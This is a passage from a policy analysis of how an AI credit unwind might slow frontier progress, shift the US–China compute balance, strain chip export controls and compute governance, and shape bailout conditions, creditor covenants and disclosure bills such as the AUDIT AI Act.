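| 2: unprofitable labs do too | 2.5 months | 50–100% | 0.3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months |
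| 3: hyperscalers also cut back | 5.3–7.1 months | 100% | 1.1 months | 3.4 months | 7.1 months |

For level 3, for example, the middle estimate is 6.2 × 1 × 0.55 = 3.4 months. The assumption about algorithms changes the result by a factor of nearly five, far more than whether the hyperscalers make a mild or a severe cut.

A level 1 or level 2 delay would be hard to notice. Failed training runs, safety pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October 2026, according to Parrack, and frontier AI kept advancing. A level 3 delay would be noticeable, particularly if it lasted. After a second year as bad as the first, the compute delay would be 8 to 11.5 months, and the delay in AI between two months and nearly a year.

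The high estimates could still be too low if investors gave up on AI for good. Growth might then never return to its old rate, so the gap would widen every year and the delay would be closer to the several years that Whitfill and colleagues found. The estimates could also be too low if the money ran out during a shift to methods that need much more compute, as large-scale RL did.

Timing could make the delay much less important. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect AI that can fully automate AI research to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. New compute comes online long after the lending that funds it, so even if lenders pulled back early that year, most of the shortfall would come too late to affect the 2027 milestone, though it might slow later progress. The forecasters' record is a reason for caution. Three months before METR's Anthropic report, under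 even their most aggressive model, so large a speed-up by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. Their forecasts were too conservative then, but that doesn't show that their new dates are right.

### A change of leader

At level 2, the labs' ranking would change more than the speed of frontier progress. Suppose OpenAI had to cut its research compute by 75%, to roughly what its first-quarter surplus could have paid for. Under the square-root rule, it would work at half speed and fall six months further behind its planned progress every year. That is a long time when competitors release new models every few months. Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, might fund the company to prevent this.

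Rising costs push in the same direction. Matsuoka assumes that frontier labs want 2.5 times as much training compute each year while its price falls by 25%. The cost of a run then rises from $1.5 billion in 2026 to

$1.5bn × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ ≈ $18bn

in 2030. If memory stays scarce and the price falls by only 10% a year, the cost reaches $38 billion. Alphabet or Meta could pay that out of profits. A lab that depended on investors would have to persuade them again for every generation of models.

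A credit unwind would hurt developers who follow the frontier less than those at it. Matsuoka expects the cost of matching the previous generation of frontier models, by building on free-to-download ones, to fall from tens of millions of dollars towards $5 million. Few developers would need to issue bonds to raise that much. An unwind could therefore slow progress at the frontier while cheaper models kept improving, which would narrow the gap, at least until the followers ran out of better models to learn from.

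### Would China catch up?

China's government can direct state banks and funds to keep lending when private lenders stop, so Chinese companies could keep building through an American credit unwind. They have more trouble finding chips to buy than getting financing.

The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

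Money can't close that gap quickly, because new memory factories take years to build. Chinese chips also have buggy, poorly documented software, and Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for at least a few years when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The shortage has already slowed the Chinese lab DeepSeek, since using Huawei's chips delayed the training of one of its models, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

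China is less far behind in installed compute, which includes imported chips. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one. If both countries had planned to grow at the same rate and only the United States suffered the milder version of level 3, the ratio would fall to about six to one after a year. A leading American lab's compute advantage over a Chinese one would shrink from 3.5-fold to about 2.3-fold. By the square-root rule, the American lab would then do research about 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese lab, instead of 1.9 times.

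Parrack's argument is about deliberate pacing, in which American labs keep their chips and could speed up again if China came close. In a credit unwind, labs would not have that option, because the missing chips take months or years to replace.

American chips could also go to China, because an unwind might leave Nvidia with stock it couldn't sell at home and a good reason to lobby for exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Exports on that scale could help Chinese labs more than years of subsidies.

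Parrack puts the American lead in models, as opposed to chips, at only a few months, so a level 3 delay could in principle erase it. But Chinese labs partly rely on American progress, because they train on the outputs of American models and can copy or steal methods. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American labs would therefore leave them with less to learn from. China would probably close the gap by less than the length of the American delay, unless it also got the chips that American companies could no longer afford.

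## What an unwind would change for compute governance

An unwind that left American companies with unwanted chips would test compute governance, the attempt to govern AI through the hardware it runs on. Governments have a much better chance of keeping track of chips than of models. A model is a file that anyone who gets hold of it can copy in hours, while training one at the frontier takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

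### Why chips are easier to govern than models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument for governing AI through compute. Large data centres are detectable from satellite images and electricity demand. Access is excludable, because a chipmaker can refuse a sale and a cloud company can cut off a customer. Compute is quantifiable, in chips or in the number of calculations a training run needs. Production of advanced chips is concentrated in so few companies that a rule binding Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers reaches most of the market.

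The same paper warned that such controls could concentrate power and would weaken as better algorithms let developers reach the same result with fewer chips.

Governments had put only some of this into practice by late 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| American export controls on AI chips | In force since October 2022, with many changes | Sellers turning some buyers away |
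| EU duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | In force since August 2025 | Counting training compute |
| California's duties for models above 10²⁶ calculations | In force since January 2026 | Counting training compute |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Commerce Department proposal of January 2024 | Cloud companies knowing who rents |
| Location checks on exported chips | Congressional bill of May 2025 | Finding a chip after its sale |

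President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies report very large training runs and computing clusters to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Federal policymakers have since paid more attention to finished models. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary government review before release, which five Democratic senators criticised as opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner has proposed making government testing of the most advanced models mandatory (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*, 2026). A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of four frontier labs twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*,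 2026). The freeze would probably cover California's law.

### Fewer owners

Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they were the only ones still buying, as in the level 2 case, their share would rise to 86% in a year. For every 100 units of compute that existed at the end of 2025, they would add 109 to their 71 while everyone else stayed at 29, which would give them 180 of 209 units.

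Inspectors would have fewer companies to visit, and those companies already have large legal departments and detailed records. But some outside checks would disappear. A neocloud rents its chips to other companies, so it can ask who a customer is and notice an unusually large training run. When Google trains a model on its own chips, no separate cloud company can do this. In *After the AI Crash*, a paper from a Vanderbilt University policy centre, Ramzanali (2026) proposes separating AI models from data centres, modelled on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. That would put an outside company back between the model developer and the chips.

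The remaining owners would also be harder to punish. If five companies account for nearly all new AI construction, a government that cuts one of them off from chips risks hurting the whole economy, so a regulator might not dare to act even with excellent information about a company. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) calls this sort of influence structural power, the ability to shape the conditions under which everyone else operates.

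### Chips for sale in a hurry

American export law applies to a chip whoever holds it, so it also binds a lender that seizes one. But a liquidator that might sell chips only once has less reason to screen buyers carefully than Nvidia, which has to stay on good terms with the government for years. A wave of defaults would mean more chips being sold by sellers with little experience of screening buyers.

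Selling a data centre's chips to many buyers would also make them harder to find. On Matsuoka's assumptions, an H100 and its cooling use about 910 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs 91 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. If 100 buyers took 1,000 chips each, each lot would need less than one megawatt, about as much as a large office building.

Even small leaks could matter to China, which has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. If 2% of that American compute went to China, Chinese compute would rise by about 14%.

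Falling prices would make smuggling more profitable too. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 in America and sells for $45,000 in China. If the American price halves and the Chinese price stays the same, the smuggler's margin doubles from $15,000 to $30,000. The trade is already large. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported on a network that had smuggled $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about as much as CoreWeave had spent on GPUs by September 2025.

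Most repossessed chips would probably stay in the data centers that already power them, and a foreign buyer might do better to buy the company that owns them. The US government can block such purchases on national security grounds, but it doesn't always. The battery maker A123 Systems, which had won a federal grant of about $249 million, went bankrupt in 2012, and the Chinese car-parts company Wanxiang bought most of it for $257 million. US officials approved the sale after A123's government contracts went to an American buyer.

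Something similar has happened with a frontier lab's shares. The bankrupt crypto exchange FTX owned about 8% of Anthropic and sold most of its stake for $884 million in March 2024. The largest buyer, which belonged to Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala, paid about $500 million.

A failed lab would also leave behind its models, which chip controls don't cover. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* warns that a fire sale could hand valuable intellectual property to foreign adversaries or American monopolists. The think tank wants a law that would turn failed AI and compute providers into public utilities and pay for the conversion with a levy on the industry.

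### When compute is cheap

Export controls and high prices both work by keeping compute scarce. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that, reaching California's threshold takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, that costs about $190 million. If rents fell by 36%, as they could when unprofitable labs give up their chips, it would cost about $122 million.

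The threshold would still work, since it is based on the number of calculations rather than their cost. But more developers could afford to cross it, and California's strictest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded startup with less revenue than that could train a model above the threshold on cheap chips and avoid those duties.

Cheap compute would also strain checks on cloud customers. A neocloud with empty racks and interest to pay has a strong reason not to ask a new customer many questions. Chip export controls have mostly covered hardware shipments, so a Chinese company can often rent chips abroad that it can't import. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, but such a law would be hardest to enforce in a slump, when it would be most useful.

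Governments could also take advantage of low prices. Ramzanali proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud and keep funding AI research that companies abandon. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year would cost $154 million after the fall in rents, down from $240 million. Safety researchers outside the labs could do a lot with those machines if someone set them aside for that purpose.

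In most of these cases, an unwind would leave chip manufacturing as concentrated as before but make chips already sold harder to track. Rules aimed at Nvidia and TSMC would therefore remain more effective than rules aimed at whoever owns or rents the chips. But Nvidia would be keener to sell abroad, and the government might be keener to let it. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds.

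### The argument over a rescue

A government that lends to a struggling AI company can attach conditions to the loan. That possibility got little attention until 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that she expected a federal "backstop" to help finance the company's data centres, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*.

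She soon withdrew the remark. Futurism's *No Bailouts* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as adding that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI" and argued that if one frontier lab failed, others would take its place. But Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* recounts that weeks later Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "We can’t afford to go backwards". These statements are compatible, because a government can let OpenAI fail and still feel compelled to support AI investment as a whole.

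Attention then moved from guarantees to shares:

- Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give American public funds a 5% stake, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, a stake.
- Senator Bernie Sanders wants to put 50% of the top AI companies into a public fund, with board seats and votes, as Quartz reported.
- Ramzanali opposes a bailout, but says that any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares.

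Trump has also considered public stakes. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026).

None of these plans is mainly about AI safety. The conditions in the AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* include a living wage, health insurance and childcare for workers. A government that wanted safety conditions would have to write most of them from scratch.

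### How much safety a loan could buy

A company should accept any conditions that cost it less than the help is worth. Suppose a federal guarantee lets OpenAI borrow $100 billion at 8% instead of 15%, saving it $7 billion a year. At its first-quarter pace, OpenAI spends about $34 billion a year on research and development. If the government made it move a tenth of that to safety research, the cost would be $3.4 billion a year, less than the guarantee saves.

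The government has less bargaining power once the company has the money. If OpenAI broke its promises, the government could call in the loan, but that would bankrupt the company it had just rescued, so OpenAI might not believe the threat. It would help to pay in stages as a lab passes inspections, much as a lender on a delayed draw loan releases money as chips arrive.

Conditions would also bind only the companies that needed help. Alphabet and Meta could refuse the money, while OpenAI would take on obligations they did not have. Safety rules written into law would cover all three.

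Haste is another difficulty. Ramzanali cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis, as a law that Congress put together quickly and that left the largest banks bigger than before. A rescue can happen even faster. Officials with one weekend to save a lab would probably copy terms from earlier bailouts, which cover pay, dividends and repayment.

Critics also worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. Suppose a project has an even chance of making $10 billion or losing $12 billion. It loses $1 billion on average, so a sensible company would decline it. But if the company expects the government to cover $8 billion of any loss, it gains $3 billion on average by going ahead. In AI, that could mean larger chip orders and a faster race at the frontier, so the prospect of a rescue could undo some of the good done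 by the conditions attached to it. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to rule out public funds in advance, whatever the circumstances, but a later Congress facing a recession could ignore the pledge. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun, through subsidies and federal investments.

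A government that owns shares also has a financial interest in fast growth. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public, and OpenAI was worth $840 billion in early 2026. If a strict safety rule cut both values by 10%, a 5% public stake in each company would lose about $12 billion in total, and a 50% stake about $117 billion. Resource Insights (2026) adds that a state with shares will be tempted to spend more to save its first investment. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects from the right that public stakes would concentrate power in Washington.

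The government already has some of this conflict of interest, because the Treasury collects tax on AI profits. A 5% stake would give it another reason to want growth but very little control, whereas a large stake with votes would at least give it a way to insist on caution.

### What happened with the car makers

The rescue of General Motors and Chrysler is a fair test, because the government used it to pursue aims other than repayment. In December 2008 the Bush administration lent the two companies $17.4 billion. The loans limited executive pay and required each company to produce a plan for becoming viable and meeting federal fuel-economy rules. In March 2009 the Obama administration rejected both plans and made GM's chief executive resign. It then financed both companies through bankruptcy.

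The hurried first loan had weak terms, but it was small enough that the government could demand stronger ones three months later. The whole car programme eventually cost about $80 billion, and taxpayers recovered about $70 billion of that.

One condition worked particularly well. The Italian carmaker Fiat received 20% of Chrysler and could earn another 15% in three steps. One step required Chrysler to build a car in America that travelled 40 miles on a gallon of fuel, and Chrysler met that requirement in January 2012. The target was easy to measure, and missing it would have left Fiat with fewer Chrysler shares without bankrupting Chrysler.

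Government ownership of GM did much less for safety. The Treasury held a majority of GM's shares at first, but chose to stay out of daily business. While the Treasury was a shareholder, some GM employees knew of an ignition fault that could switch off the engine and disable the airbags. GM began its recall in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, and its compensation fund eventually linked 124 deaths to the fault. Nothing suggests that public ownership delayed the recall, but it didn't bring the fault to light either.

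AI safety has no standard measure like miles per gallon for fuel economy, so conditions on a rescued company's compute would be easier to check than a promise to build safe models. The terms of the rescue could require the company to report its largest clusters, identify its customers, admit inspectors, or reserve 5% of its chips for outside safety researchers.

OpenAI has already made similar concessions. In October 2025 it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring, on which much of SoftBank's planned investment depended. They obtained commitments that a safety committee could halt the release of a model, and that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. The attorneys general had time to negotiate and no public money at stake, but officials arranging a rescue would probably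 have neither advantage.

### What creditors can demand already

Private lenders can act before a crisis because their contracts contain covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as to stay insured or not take on more debt. Many contracts also contain step-in rights, which let a lender take over a failing borrower's role in a project and keep the project running. CoreWeave's lenders can go further and seize the shares of the company that owns the chips.

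Lease guarantors can influence which hardware gets installed. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) describes three data centres that the developer TeraWulf is preparing for Anthropic in Kentucky, with 401 megawatts of computing capacity and about $19 billion of rent over 20 years. Google agreed in November 2026 to back the rent. For the first six years of coverage, Google can't walk away from a lease as long as its own chips in the building can draw at least half the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. Anthropic could presumably install other chips, but that would make the guarantee less secure for TeraWulf's lenders. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is stricter because that campus can host only Nvidia's systems.

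These terms protect the guarantor's sales. The published accounts of the CoreWeave loans, the Ohio guarantee and the Kentucky agreement mention no right to stop a dangerous training run or demand a safety test. Parts of some contracts are secret, so such a term could exist, but a lender has little reason to ask for one, because an unsafe model doesn't threaten its loan as long as the customer keeps paying.

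At least one agreement between a lab and its backer includes safety language. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025, they extended Microsoft's rights to cover models built after OpenAI reaches human-level AI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". They didn't publish those guardrails.

Lenders have accepted public-interest terms in other industries. Since 2003 many large banks have signed the Equator Principles, which commit them to requiring environmental and social safeguards at the mines, dams and power plants they finance. A similar code for data centres could require borrowers to check their customers. It would be weakest in a slump, because lenders would prefer a doubtful tenant to an empty data centre.

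If Congress made safety testing compulsory, creditors could have a stronger motive to ask labs for proof of it. Loan agreements commonly require the borrower to obey the law, so a lab that skipped the tests might also be in breach of its loans.

Creditors also have less control in a bankruptcy than they have under their contracts. An American company that files for bankruptcy gets an automatic stay, which stops most creditors from taking its property without the court's permission. Regulators can still enforce safety laws during the stay. In a 1986 case about leaking toxic waste, the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee can't abandon property in breach of laws that protect public health. The trustee of a failed lab might likewise have to keep the lab's models secure, but only if a law already required it.

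### The Senate's disclosure bill

On 19 November 2026 four senators introduced the AUDIT AI Act, which would make companies disclose more about how they pay for AI. Democrats Mark Warner and Angela Alsobrooks and Republicans John Kennedy and Mike Rounds all sit on the Senate Banking Committee. The bill would give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, 180 days to write the rules, according to *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026).

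IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026) lists most of the duties. Listed companies outside finance would have to:

- identify the joint ventures, special-purpose vehicles and other arrangements that finance their AI infrastructure, including leases and guarantees, in quarterly and annual reports
- state whether they have an AI governance policy and a board committee responsible for AI, and explain themselves if they don't
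- add a standard section on AI risks to their annual reports if AI matters a lot to their business, covering, for example, dependence on a few compute providers

The SEC would decide whether companies must also name their main counterparties and disclose each financing vehicle's debt. It would study how companies account for model training and how long they assume their chips will last.

The bill had no number when the senators released it. If Congress does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Warner's priority for the remaining weeks was a bipartisan AI safety bill, with disclosure to follow.

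It would also miss some important borrowers, such as OpenAI and SB Energy, which aren't publicly listed. Investors would learn about them mainly through Nvidia, Oracle and other listed partners. An earlier bill from Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal focuses on lenders. It would have a Treasury research office collect figures on AI exposure from banks, insurers and funds, according to AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). Together the two bills would cover most of the financing chain.

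### Could investors' reports help find the chips?

Financial disclosures can give a rough count of the GPUs behind a loan. CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan of May 2026 covers 71.42% of the equipment's cost, so the equipment costs about $4.3 billion. In Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark, computing equipment for 84,000 GPUs costs $5.6 billion. The loan should therefore help finance around 65,000 GPUs of a similar type.

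Financial disclosure wouldn't show a regulator where the chips are, who is using them or what for. Companies publish quarterly accounts weeks after the quarter ends, and the hyperscalers buy most of their chips without a separate vehicle. Another Warner proposal would help with location, because it would make large AI data centres publish their energy and water use and their backup generation, according to Capitol Releases. A regulator could match the owner in one set of reports with the building in the other, but neither set would reveal a training run.

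The lenders know more than either bill would make public. Loans secured on GPUs pay out only as chips arrive, so the lenders need private registers of where those chips are. An unwind could leave those registers out of date, because a buyer who pays cash for repossessed chips has no lender to report to. Officials could ask for the records before the chips are sold, and the disclosures in the AUDIT AI Act could help them identify the lenders.

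### Safety budgets and politics in a bust

A lab short of money could decide it can no longer afford to race. If OpenAI fell behind at level 2, the other labs would have one fewer close rival and might take more time for testing. But Google, Anthropic and Meta would still be competing with one another, and OpenAI would need revenue urgently enough to be tempted to release models early. The pressure to race would ease more clearly at level 3, when every lab would have to slow down.

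Safety work would be an easy target for cuts. Larsen and Dean's illustrative lab uses 83% of its compute for research on capabilities and for serving customers. The other 17% covers idle chips, misuse filters and all its safety research, so the lab could lose that much compute without touching capabilities research or customer service. A sensible lab wouldn't go that far, because unsafe products drive customers away, but research on risks from future models brings in no money. In early 2023 Microsoft disbanded one of its AI ethics teams during a round of 10,000 job cuts, while it was investing billions in OpenAI.

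Independent safety groups could also lose funding in an unwind, since many of their donors made their money in technology. FTX's charitable fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes before the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned within days, and many groups never received the money they had been promised.

Legislators would probably become more willing to regulate AI companies, though mainly their finances. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting in July 2002, a month after WorldCom admitted its false accounts. The AUDIT AI Act also came during a sell-off, in which the Nasdaq share index had lost 10% in a week.

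Support for rules on frontier models could instead fall, because a crash would make it easier to dismiss powerful AI as hype. The Open Markets Institute, in its case against bailouts, already asserts that there is no evidence superintelligence is possible. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, see a chance for Democrats to build a lasting majority by refusing to rescue the industry. A politician could win votes that way without taking any interest in what the models can do.
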